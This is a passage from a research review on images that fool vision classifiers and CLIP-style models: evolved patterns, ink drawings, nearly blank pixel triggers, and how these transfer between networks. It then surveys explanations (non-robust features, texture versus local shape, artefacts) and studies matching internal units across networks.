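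The evidence on convergence is less precise, because Nguyen and colleagues judged the similarity of the pictures by eye. Among the digits, images for 9, 6 and 2 fooled both networks most often. For each of these three, independent runs of evolution produced similar designs, which both networks classified as that digit with at least 99% confidence.

These are favourable examples, since the researchers chose the digits whose images had transferred best. The digit images are also only 28 by 28 grey pixels, and CPPNs start with simple patterns, so there are few designs that a short run is likely to reach. Similar patterns even appeared for different digits. Images for 3 and 8 often looked alike, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network uses some of the same features for both, because a 3 and its mirror image make an 8.

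On ImageNet, separate runs often produced different pictures for the same label, as with the lizards and the small dogs, yet images commonly transferred between the retrained copies. Both results make sense if each network accepts many kinds of picture for a label, the networks share many of those kinds, and each search finds only one of them, largely by luck.

If two runs with the same network can end in different pictures, then different pictures from two networks are not evidence that the networks differ. A useful test of convergence would have to check whether pictures from many pairs of runs on the same network are more alike than pictures from many pairs of runs on different networks. Nguyen and colleagues report no such comparison.

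They also ran an experiment that shows how many designs can fool a network. They collected images that fooled a digit network, put them in an extra class for fooling images, trained a new network on the enlarged collection and started evolution again. Evolution still found new images that worked, which should have been hard if each digit had only one successful design. After 15 rounds, the extra class made up about a quarter of the training images, and the network's median confidence in newly evolved images was still 99.15%. The median never fell below 72%.

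The same treatment worked much better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network with 9,000 fooling images in a 1,001st class, and the median confidence that evolution could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The new network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into the fooling class, although it had never seen images like them, so it had apparently learned to recognise the general look of CPPN images. The drop in confidence therefore does not necessarily mean that evolution could no longer find designs for school buses or starfish.

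### Tom White's ink drawings

Some of the most striking cases of transfer come from the artist Tom White, of the School of Design at Victoria University of Wellington. He built a system that makes abstract ink drawings for classifiers. It randomly varies the position and thickness of the strokes and the colour of the ink, and keeps the changes that several networks score highly. White then prints the drawing, photographs the print and runs the photograph through the networks.

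White (2019), in *Shared Visual Abstractions*, describes a print that the system made for the label "tick", the small blood-sucking animal, using six ImageNet networks as judges. White tested a photograph of the print on those six and on seven other networks that had not been used to make it. The photograph scored very high for "tick" on all 13. One of the seven, InceptionResNetV2, responded more strongly to the print than to any of the 50 photographs of ticks in ImageNet's validation set.

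This result is not directly comparable with the 20.7% transfer between GoogLeNet and AlexNet, though it looks much better. The 2014 figure covers good and bad images for all 1,000 labels, whereas White's result is for a single print. He describes ten of the prints as generally recognisable to ImageNet networks but gives no success rate for all the drawings the system attempted.

Using six judges probably helped a great deal in making the images convince other networks. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans (2018)* cites Liu and colleagues, who worked with altered photographs and found that an image optimised to fool five models is more likely to fool a sixth than one optimised against a single model. Exploiting a peculiarity of one network does little to raise an image's average score across six. The images also had to survive being printed and photographed,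 which rules out any that depend on exact pixel values.

The print's advantage over the 50 photographs is less surprising than it sounds, because White's system optimised only for network scores. A photographer taking a picture of a tick has other aims, and the picture may include grass, skin or a finger. White compares the result to cartooning, where an artist removes the details of an individual and keeps what distinguishes the type. Still, the test shows that the print's advantage carried over to a network that had not guided the drawing.

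All 13 networks had learned from ImageNet, however, so White trained several networks on his own photographs of human eyes and faces and used them to make a drawing of an eye. He showed it to Google Vision, a commercial service whose training data he did not know, and its labels included "Face", "Eye", "Eyebrow" and "Eyelash". This is a harder test than any in the 2014 paper, because both the architecture and the training data changed. But it is again only one drawing, and a service that returns a list of labels has more chances to be right than a classifier that White judges on its first answer.

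#### The survey

White also tested whether people could interpret the drawings. He showed four pairs of drawings to 12 students who did not know the research. For each pair, the students chose from the same four answers: chicken, tripod, cabbage and starfish. Every student matched all four pairs correctly.

A student who guessed each answer separately would have a (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, chance of getting all four right. A student who noticed that there were four pairs and four answers might use each answer once. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to do that, so the chance would be 1 in 24. Even if all 12 students guessed this way, the expected number of perfect scores would be less than one. The probability of 12 perfect scores is (1/24)¹², or about 3 in 100 million billion.

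The students were therefore not guessing, but that leaves open how much they recognised. They had to choose among four objects that look very different. A rough impression of a tripod's three legs or a starfish's five arms would be enough to tell either from a cabbage. A student who identified three of the pairs would also get the fourth by elimination. Colour may have helped too, since the system chose the inks. The survey would have been much harder with "octopus", "spider" and "snowflake" as alternatives to the starfish, or with no list at all.

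The number of students matters less than the number of drawings. Twelve students gave the same answers, which shows that these four matches are easy but provides little information about the next drawing the system might make. White does not explain how he chose the four categories.

The drawing style also favours images that people can recognise. The system uses a few bold strokes of ink on paper, as human artists do to depict objects, and could not have produced static or an endless grid of tiny buttons. It therefore finds only those images networks accept that also look like drawings. White concludes that people and machines share visual representations, and his results support this for some simple shapes. This makes the drawings good examples of common visual cues but poor candidates for alien concepts.

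### The 2014 experiment on newer classifiers

AlexNet is an old design, and later networks might not have the same problem. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the 2014 evolution experiment on AlexNet and two later classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 is a deeper network that, like AlexNet, passes the same small filters over the whole picture. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and learns how to combine information from them.

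They used both original encodings, CPPNs and the direct one, and a simpler method of their own called SPOOF. SPOOF starts with a black canvas and changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, up to 50,000 times, keeping each change only if it raises the classifier's confidence in the chosen label. The table shows the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet labels.

| Method | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
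|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, 2014 settings | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, longer search | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct encoding, 2014 settings | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct encoding, longer search | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

The AlexNet figures for the 2014 settings are close to the original 88.11% and 21.59%, so the old results replicate. With about 50,000 tries per label instead of 8,000, the direct encoding does slightly better than CPPNs on AlexNet, although in 2014 it seemed unable to match them on ImageNet. Its poor results then were due mainly to the short search, and regular patterns are not necessary for high confidence.

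ViT-B/16, the newest of the three architectures, was the easiest to fool with static, and SPOOF reached a median of 95% on it after only 13,700 tries. SPOOF's images are nearly empty and look like scattered dots. SPOOF changed 2.35% of the pixels for AlexNet, 1.25% for ResNet-50 and 3.62% for ViT-B/16.

Gupta and colleagues also added an extra class for fooling images, but it protected the classifiers much less than it had in 2014. Evolution with CPPNs still reached medians of 83.97% on AlexNet, 60.05% on ResNet-50 and 75.42% on ViT-B/16. This is probably because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, while Nguyen and colleagues trained the whole network.

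For all three classifiers, a search can find an unrecognisable image for almost any label, but this does not show that the same images would fool all three. Gupta and colleagues made a separate set of images for each classifier and report no test of one classifier's images on another.

*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) leaves a similar gap. CLIP is a model trained on pictures and their captions. It turns each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training brings a picture's embedding close to its caption's. Freiberger and colleagues looked for single images that match many descriptions at once. One of these images scored about 0.54 on CLIP's measure of similarity for the titles of ten famous artworks, while the artworks themselves scored only about 0.3 for their own titles.

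They then showed that a version of CLIP with a different image network has the same weakness, as do two newer models, BLIP and SigLIP. They made new images for each model, so they again showed that the weakness recurs without testing whether an image made for one model works on another.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a transfer test. They shifted all of CLIP's picture and caption embeddings a fixed distance towards each other without changing the network itself. An image made for 25 ImageNet labels outscored 99.92% of the real photographs with those labels before the shift, but only 3.2% after it. Evidently, a fooling image can depend on details so specific that it fails on a slightly adjusted version of the model it was made for.

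### Nearly blank images do not carry over

In *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), the three SPOOF researchers and Akshat Pandya tested finished images on other models. They used two open versions of CLIP, which cut pictures into patches of 16 and 32 pixels respectively, and DINOv3, which learns from pictures without captions or labels. None of these models has a built-in list of labels, so the researchers gave each one 1,000 targets. For CLIP, each target was the embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a" followed by an ImageNet class. For DINOv3, it was the average embedding of the 50 validation photographs in a class.

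The search resembles SPOOF but starts from a white canvas and keeps a change if it brings the picture's embedding closer to the chosen target. It succeeds if the embedding ends up closer to that target than to any of the other 999. With the 16-pixel CLIP, the search succeeded for 94.1% of ImageNet targets after changing only 0.29% of the colour values, or roughly 440 out of 150,528. With DINOv3, it succeeded for 85.8% after changing 0.61% of the values. Control images with the same number of values changed in random places succeeded 0.1% of the time, the rate expected by chance, so the placement of the changes matters.

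They then took the finished images to other models.

| Images made with | Tested on | Target ranked first | Target in top five | Median rank of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | the same model | 93.9% | 98.4% | 1 |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 1.1% | 3.9% | 176 |
| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 0.4% | 2.0% | 321 |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | DINOv3 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 386 |
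| DINOv3 | the same model | 85.5% | 94.5% | 1 |
| DINOv3 | CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 0.2% | 0.8% | 449 |

Almost nothing carried over, even between the two versions of CLIP. All four transfers did better than a random image, which would have a median rank of about 500, and the median of 176 between the CLIP versions suggests that a faint trace of the target remains. But a search engine using the second model would be unlikely to return the image.

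Gupta and colleagues call the images model-specific triggers and do not regard them as depictions of anything. They also gradually blended each image into a real photograph of its target. The similarity to the target usually dropped sharply partway through and recovered only as the photograph came to dominate the blend, so the dots do not seem to work as a rough version of the photograph.

The 1.1% is far below the 64.4% of 2014, but the two experiments differ in several ways. They tested different models, and the new test ranks embeddings, while the old one used a classifier's labels. The 64.4% also comes from two copies of one architecture trained on the same photographs, and the new experiment has no such pair. The 20.7% and 17.3% between AlexNet and GoogLeNet are closer equivalents, and they are still many times higher than 1.1%.

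The kind of image is probably a large part of the explanation. CPPN patterns have colours, edges and textures that extend over much of the picture, while the dots depend on a few hundred exact values. In a small check with 64 targets, ordinary JPEG compression cut the success rate of the CLIP images on their own model from 93.8% to 14.1%, and trimming the edges cut it to 4.7%. Images that fail on their own model after a slight crop are unlikely to work on a different one. By contrast, the evolved starfish kept its label when Dileep George photographed it at an angle with a phone, as did White's tick after it was printed and photographed.

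Earlier work with altered photographs had similar results. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) changed a few pixels in real photographs to make classifiers mislabel them. The changes fooled other architectures only to some extent, and the researchers concluded that the changes depended mostly on the particular network.

The 2014 transfer tests left out static and scattered dots, the images in which people can find the least. That omission matters for the search for alien visual concepts. Of the images tested in the work covered here, the nearly blank ones are the closest to static, and those that convince one model rarely convince another.

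Directly comparing how well patterns, static and dots transfer would require images of all three kinds made for the same set of classifiers. The SPOOF experiments produced these for AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, with an image for each of the 1,000 labels. The only remaining step would be to show each classifier the images made for the other two.

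## Why different networks accept the same unrecognisable images

Evolved patterns kept their label about two thirds of the time on a retrained copy of the same network, and about a fifth of the time between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. An explanation has to cover both why a single network gives high confidence to pictures unlike any in its training set and why a second network often assigns the same label out of 1,000. Explaining the confidence may not explain the agreement, since two networks can give the same picture different labels, both with high confidence.

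### Confidence far from any photograph

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the networks' confidence in unrecognisable images to the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model estimates p(label | image), the probability of each label for a given image. A generative model estimates the joint probability of label and image, which also gives p(image), the probability of the image occurring at all. The classifiers in these experiments are discriminative. They divide the space of all possible images into one region per label, and most of that space contains no photographs.

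A toy classifier shows what can happen there. Suppose it has to tell school buses from other vehicles using two measurements of a picture, x₁ for its yellowness and x₂ for the strength of its black bands, where zero is average. A typical bus is at (1, 1) and a typical other vehicle at (−1, −1). The score is w·x with w = (1, 1), which is simply x₁ + x₂, and the confidence in "school bus" is

1 / (1 + exp(−(x₁ + x₂)))

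A typical bus scores 2 and gets a confidence of 0.88. A picture at (5, 5), far yellower and more banded than a typical bus, scores 10 and gets 0.99995.

The classifier's formula gives exactly the right probability for each class if both classes are equally common and each forms a round cloud around its typical point, with a variance of 2 in each measurement. Pictures at (5, 5) are then about 3,400 times rarer than pictures at (1, 1), but almost all of the few that occur are buses. A generative model could measure this rarity by estimating p(image). Nguyen and colleagues suggest discounting the confidence when p(image) is low, but they could not test this on ImageNet because the generative models of the time did not scale to such data.

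This explanation predicts that confidence can keep rising as a picture moves further in the direction a classifier associates with a label, however odd the picture becomes. Finding that confidence reliably falls as pictures become less like photographs would count against it. A picture must differ from photographs in the right direction, not just by a large amount. Static looks nothing like a photograph, yet the original pixel-by-pixel search failed to reach high confidence for most labels on AlexNet.

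Far from the training data, whether two networks agree depends on whether they weigh the same features. Suppose a second toy classifier has w = (2, 0), so it ignores the bands and counts the yellow twice. It gives the typical bus and the typical other vehicle the same confidences as the original classifier, 0.88 and 0.12, and it also agrees with the original at (5, 5). But at (−2, 12), a heavily banded picture with less yellow than average, the original gives "school bus" a confidence of 0.99995 and the second classifier gives it 0.02. The discriminative account does not explain why different networks would weigh the same features.

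### One cue can be enough

In the original toy classifier, a picture at (10, 0) has only average banding but gets the same confidence, 0.99995, as one at (5, 5). The score is a sum, so enough of one cue makes up for the absence of another. If real networks work roughly like this, repeating a cue should raise the confidence, and erasing some of the copies should lower it.

That fits the slight drop in the networks' confidence when Nguyen and colleagues removed repeated elements from evolved pictures. They concluded that networks tend to learn low- and middle-level features rather than the global structure of objects.

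Confidence can fall only slightly even when much of the evidence is lost. Cutting the toy classifier's score from 10 to 5 lowers its confidence only from 0.99995 to 0.993. Raw scores would have been a better measure of how much each copy contributed.

#### Texture and local shape

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed networks and people pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks tended to name the object that supplied the texture, while people tended to name the one that supplied the shape. In the same year, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge showed that a network can classify ImageNet photographs well by examining small patches separately and adding up the evidence, ignoring how the patches are arranged. Both results would help explain why a network classifies an endless grid of buttons as a remote control.

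In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute the emphasis on texture. They point out that the textures in the 2019 pictures included colours and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object. Participants in the 2019 study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of cue at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy networks and people kept. They smoothed away texture, or cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid disrupts the overall shape of an object, while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the outline of a part. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without overall shape, but only 28% without local shape. People kept 76% without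 local shape, a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer design, kept 65%.

The comparison between texture and local shape is slightly uneven. By the researchers' measures, this kind of smoothing leaves about half the texture in a photograph, while the 6-by-6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. The 80% may therefore understate how much networks depend on texture.

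The 83% matters more for the evolved pictures, because it means that an ordinary ImageNet network can largely do without an object's layout if pieces about 75 pixels wide stay intact. Each piece can hold several bars or buttons. The explanation is nearly the same whether one calls them texture or local shape.

If networks accept fooling images mainly because they depend on local pieces, newer networks that depend on them less should be harder to fool. Burgert and colleagues count vision transformers among the designs that can reduce the dependence on local shape, but the evidence that they are harder to fool is mixed. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the evolution experiment, a vision transformer was somewhat harder than AlexNet to fool with CPPN patterns but much easier to fool with static.

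A single cue's power to trigger a label also explains only part of the agreement between networks. Any of several cues could be enough for a label such as "school bus", so two networks will agree about a picture of bars only if both have learned to use bars. The training data is the obvious candidate for what leads them to learn the same cue.

### Patterns in the data that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that photographs contain patterns that reliably accompany a label but that people do not notice. Networks learn these patterns because training rewards accuracy, whether or not a cue makes sense to a person. Two networks trained on similar photographs would therefore probably learn similar patterns. The paper's evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are slightly altered photographs, not from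 evolved images.

The proposal depends on a distinction between robust and non-robust features. Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let a feature f assign a number to each picture x. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an opponent changes each picture, within a fixed limit ε, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

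For a feature of the form f(x) = w·x, the most harmful change of size ε lowers y·f(x) by ε times the length of w. Suppose y·f(x) averages 0.3 and w has length 1. With ε = 0.2, the average falls to 0.1 and the feature still points to the right class, but with ε = 0.5, it falls to −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong one. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the limit on ε, which researchers usually set so that people hardly notice the change.

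#### Training a network on wrong labels

To test whether non-robust features contain real information about a class, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which they were almost the only useful guide to the labels:

1. They trained a standard classifier on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. For each training photograph, they chose a target label, either at random or by a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list.
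3. They altered the photograph very slightly so that the classifier would give it the target label.
4. They filed the altered photograph under the target label and trained a new network on the resulting collection.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The limit on the alterations was 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, an alteration of that size changes each value by about 2 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

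To a person, the labels in this training set look wrong. Under the fixed rule, every cat is labelled "deer" and every deer "dog", so a network that learned from the visible animals would label a real deer "dog". The new network instead gave 43.7% of the test photographs their correct label and only 16.2% the shifted one. With random targets, it classified 63.3% correctly; guessing at random would get 10% right in either case. On a selection of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine classes, accuracy was 64.4% with the fixed rule and 87.9% with random targets.

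Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the CIFAR-10 result in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, with 33.4% accuracy using the fixed rule and 62.0% using random targets. The alterations must have included something that also occurs in real photographs of the target class, or the new network could not have recognised those photographs.

The alterations may have included faint traces of ordinary, robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested this by training a simple linear classifier on robust features alone. It reached 23.5% accuracy on real photographs after training on the random-target set, so such traces could account for some of the 63.3%. With the fixed rule it reached only 6.81%, which is below chance, so the 43.7% result is more convincing than the 63.3%.

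Ilyas and colleagues also built training sets limited to the features of one network. They adjusted an unrelated photograph until it produced nearly the same activations as a training photograph in the layer just before the output, then gave it the training photograph's label. They made one set with a standard network and another with an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alters each photograph to cause the greatest possible error before adjusting the weights, which discourages the use of non-robust features. The table shows how new networks performed after standard training on each set.

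| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary test photographs | Accuracy after small hostile changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% |
| Pictures with the standard network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% |
| Pictures with the adversarially trained network's features | 85.40% | 48.20% |

The last row suggests that part of a network's vulnerability comes from its training pictures, since changing only those made the new network much harder to mislead. However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that networks trained on pictures changed in this way are much less robust against stronger attacks.

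#### Familiar patterns in small pieces

Useful patterns that people do not notice seem like the alien visual concepts this report is about, but they could also be small pieces of things people easily recognise.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) distinguish two things a non-robust feature might respond to. One is a quirk of the dataset that has nothing to do with the visible object. The other is a small part of a familiar pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose. That texture predicts "dog" well but looks meaningless when an alteration adds only a trace of it to another picture.

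To find out, they trained a network on altered photographs with wrong labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that it had to rely on non-robust features. They then tested it on pictures built to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network should do no better than chance. With the fixed rule for labels, it should do worse than chance, because it would associate any robust features it had learned with the wrong class.

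On nine groups of ImageNet classes, where chance is 11.1%, the network trained with the fixed rule scored 21.8% to 24.4% on these pictures. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, it scored only 11.1% to 14.3%. Some non-robust features therefore seem to respond to parts of recognisable patterns, but the evidence from CIFAR-10 is weak.

Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on supposedly robust pictures go back to using non-robust features. They take this as a sign that robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones, which supports Springer and colleagues. The finding also means that the test pictures may have contained non-robust features too.

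If Springer and colleagues are right, an image may be unrecognisable because it shows a familiar thing in an unfamiliar way. This explanation fits the evolved bars and buttons quite well, but fits the static less clearly.

#### Real patterns or artefacts

A feature can help with prediction without being a property of the thing it predicts. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that the usual choice between signal and noise leaves out a third category, artefacts. One example is lens flare, such as a row of glowing discs that appears in a photograph but was not in the scene. The discs provide reliable information about where the light is and how strong it is, although their shape and colour depend as much on the lens as on the light.

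Non-robust features could likewise be useful by-products of how a particular kind of network processes pictures. But Buckner warns against dismissing them just because people cannot perceive them. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to a person may have real and striking contrasts that another bird can see.

Buckner suggests several ways to tell the two apart. One is to learn which design choices produce which features, as engineers did when they traced chequered patterns in computer-generated images to a particular processing step. Another is triangulation, or checking whether a feature appears under very different methods. A third is to test whether a feature can be used to control something as well as predict it.

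Transfer between AlexNet and GoogLeNet is limited evidence that an image contains a real pattern, because the two networks are so similar. Both pass small filters over a picture, and both learned to sort the same photographs into the same 1,000 classes. They may therefore make the same mistakes, just as two cameras with similar lenses produce similar flares that aren't in the scene. A much stronger test would be whether the image also transfers to a network trained by a different method.

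Li and colleagues used three methods that learn from pictures without labels. One teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same picture, another to fill in missing patches, and the third to remove added noise. They trained networks with each method on non-robust, robust and ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, non-robust pictures led to as little as 31% of the accuracy that ordinary pictures did, while robust pictures led to at least 79%.

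This may be partly because Li and colleagues derived the non-robust pictures from a network trained with labels. The pictures may have kept what such a network uses and lost what other methods use. But Li and colleagues also derived non-robust features from networks trained without labels, and those did not transfer to other methods either.

Adversarial examples followed the same pattern. They transferred well between three different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between two networks with the same architecture when only one had been trained with labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method. This makes the features look more like artefacts, which Buckner compares to lens flares, than like real properties of the objects pictured.

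However, the label "artefact" has limits. The features in the relabelling experiment helped a new network recognise real photographs, so they carry at least some information about the photographs. Buckner adds that what counts as an artefact depends on one's purpose, since a film director may add lens flares to a scene deliberately.

### The style of the image generator

All the evolved patterns also came from CPPNs, and the way CPPNs generate images may partly explain why different networks give these patterns the same labels.

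Nguyen and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network with an extra class for fooling images, and it also put most of the unfamiliar Picbreeder images into that class. This shows that the style of CPPN images is easy to detect. The class contained images from both the first and the last generation of each run. The first-generation images had gone through little selection, so they shared mainly their CPPN origin with the others. Training on such a class probably teaches a network the general style more than any particular trick.

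The retraining made the network harder to fool only when the new class was much larger than the others, which had about 1,300 images each. The network's error rate on the original photographs was 42.6% both before and after retraining.

The same approach failed on digits. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits. This seems plausible, because a digit is a few smooth strokes on a plain background, which is close to what a CPPN draws.

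The extra class is a crude substitute for p(image). The classifier can assign high probability to it when a picture does not look like a photograph. Unlike a true estimate of p(image), it covers only the kinds of strange picture in the training set, so a network that has learned to reject CPPN patterns might still accept static.

Style cannot be the main reason for the high confidence, because networks also labelled images without it with near certainty. Those images came from evolution with the direct encoding, gradient ascent, and later experiments with scattered dots.

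The shared CPPN style explains the agreement between networks even less well. All 1,000 champions have that style, so networks that responded only to it would give most of them the same few labels. Two networks that agree on almost two thirds of 1,000 images with different targets must be responding to something that varies from image to image.

The style may still help indirectly, because a CPPN's broad, regular shapes steer evolution away from tricks that depend on a few exact values and towards larger patterns, which another network is more likely to use as well. The style would then make it easier for the search to find pictures that networks agree on, without being the reason they agree.

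### What makes an image carry over

Of the explanations so far, only shared cues account directly for transfer. The toy classifiers show why the other explanations are not enough on their own. Being far from any photograph makes high confidence possible, and a single cue can be enough to produce it, but two networks that use different cues will still disagree. Experiments with adversarial examples support the shared-cue explanation in several ways.

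Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the wrongly labelled photographs they had made with a ResNet-50, then measured each one's accuracy on real photographs. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples misled the most accurate architectures most often. Five architectures is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that transfer depends on how readily another network learns the same features.

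Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, deliberately made adversarial examples that would not transfer between networks. For each photograph, Nakkiran searched for a small change that made one network give it the target label while ten retrained copies still labelled it correctly. The table compares these with standard adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, when no pixel value could change by more than 8 out of 255.

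| | Standard examples | Examples built not to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Misled the original network as intended | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Misled a freshly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Real photographs classified correctly after training on the examples | 23.7% | 2.5% |

Both kinds of example are almost equally effective at fooling the network that Nakkiran made them for. A new network trained on the kind that does not transfer learned nothing useful about the target classes. It learned from the visible objects instead, and gave 75.9% of real photographs the shifted label. A change can therefore mislead a network through a pattern in the data or through a flaw in that one network, and only changes of the first kind transfer to other networks.

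Crawford and colleagues altered both kinds of adversarial example with the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that are common in training. Standard examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while those built not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time and went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

The same division appears among synthetic images. The nearly blank pictures made for CLIP rarely worked after a slight crop or on another model, whereas the evolved starfish still worked when photographed crookedly and when shown to another network. The starfish therefore probably depends on a pattern that several networks use. This does not show that people use the pattern too, since standard adversarial examples also work after cropping and rotation.

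Springer and colleagues made adversarial examples aimed at a particular wrong label and counted how often other architectures gave that same label, which is also how the 2014 transfer test worked. Examples made with a standard network rarely succeeded, but those made with a network that had gone through mild adversarial training succeeded far more often. The robust features that such training encourages tend to make more sense to people, so this suggests that the features networks share most widely are among those less foreign to people.

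It also suggests an experiment with evolved images. If researchers used a mildly robust network to choose which images survive, those images should transfer better to other networks and perhaps be easier to recognise. If they transferred better but looked just as strange, that would be some evidence for alien concepts.

All this evidence about shared features comes from altered photographs, so it may not apply to evolved pictures. To check, researchers could adapt the relabelling experiment by training a new network only on evolved pictures, each with the label it was bred for, and then testing it on real photographs. If the network recognised school buses and starfish more often than chance, the evolved pictures would have to contain cues that real buses and starfish share. Failure would be harder to interpret, because evolved pictures look so different from photographs that a network might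 learn the right cues and still be unable to find them in photographs.

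## Which internal features recur across vision models

If two networks label the same evolved image a starfish because they rely on the same cue, some part of each network should respond to that cue. Most of the evidence so far comes from changing the pictures and recording the networks' labels. Looking inside the networks for the shared parts is harder because it isn't obvious which part of one network corresponds to which part of another.

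### Why units do not line up

Because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary, anyone comparing two networks has to search for each unit's partner. There may be no partner to find, even when both networks have the feature. Suppose that network A has one unit for yellow and one for dark bands, and that these two cues vary independently and by the same amount. Network B holds the same information in two mixed units:

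b₁ = (yellow + bands) / √2

b₂ = (yellow − bands) / √2

Adding b₁ and b₂ and dividing by √2 recovers yellow exactly, so network B has lost no information. But the correlation between A's yellow unit and either of B's units is only 1/√2, or about 0.71. If B spread each cue evenly over four units, the correlation would be 0.5, and over 16 units 0.25, which a search for similar pairs would probably miss.

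### Matching units in retrained networks

Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, who had helped evolve the fooling images, also took part in an early attempt to match individual units across networks. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks on ImageNet, each with nearly the same design as AlexNet but its own starting weights. Their accuracies ranged from 58.6% to 58.9%.

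The researchers recorded how strongly each unit responded to ImageNet's validation photographs. They then calculated the correlation between every unit in one network and every unit in the same layer of another, and used two methods to pair the units. The first matched each unit with its most correlated counterpart, even if several units shared the same one. The second used each counterpart only once and maximized the total correlation across all pairs.

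For most units with a close counterpart, both matching methods gave the same pair. Where they differed, the one-to-one pairs were often much worse, possibly because networks have different numbers of units for the same subject. If one network has six units for human faces and another has five, one-to-one matching must pair the sixth with an almost unrelated unit.

| Layer | Number of units | Units with no match above 0.5 |
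|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

The best pairs were nearly perfect matches, while the worst had correlations of around 0.3. Matching became much harder in the deeper layers, where networks usually combine simple cues into more complex ones.

To find out whether the unmatched units were unique to one network or mixtures of units in the other, the researchers trained a small extra layer to predict each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other. A penalty pushed most of the weights to zero. In layer 2, an average of 2.5 units predicted a unit almost as well as a weighted sum of all 256. In layer 1, the predictions used an average of 4.7 units and lost somewhat more accuracy. So in these early layers, small groups of units in different networks often represent the same information, even when no individual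 units match.

In layers 4 and 5, the predictions were about as poor with no penalty as with the heaviest one. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the features there were unique to each network or the extra layer had trained badly.

This first attempt covered one architecture and didn't compare different layers, but it makes it more puzzling that evolved images transfer between networks. Retrained ImageNet networks gave the same label to almost two thirds of each other's evolved pictures. If those networks resembled these four, they had few matching units in their deeper layers. The cues they shared must have been in the early layers, or spread across units in the deeper layers so that comparing single units would miss them.

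### Features that recur across designs and tasks

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes a search for matching units in eight much more varied models. Five of them analyse pictures and had learned from labels, from captions or from pictures alone. The other three are generators, which turn random numbers into pictures. The search works as follows:

1. A generator makes 1,600 pictures, and the models that analyse pictures process the same ones.
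2. For every unit, the program records a map of where in each picture the unit responds.
3. It calculates the correlation between the maps of each unit in the generator and each unit in another model, over all pictures and positions.
4. It keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches.
5. It keeps the generator units that have a partner in every model, and groups those that respond alike.

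The program typically found about 50 shared concepts. For pictures of tench, a fish that people often hold up for the camera, these included the fish itself and the person's head, hand and shirt, but also contours, shading and skin tone. The program had no preset list of concepts, so it could have returned patterns that people have no name for. The researchers identified the concepts by eye from a few example pictures, which is less rigorous than a survey.

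They also used the shared units to edit pictures. When they lowered the activation of one concept and used the generator to find a matching picture, the beer disappeared from a glass. This is the kind of control test that Buckner proposed for telling real patterns from artefacts.

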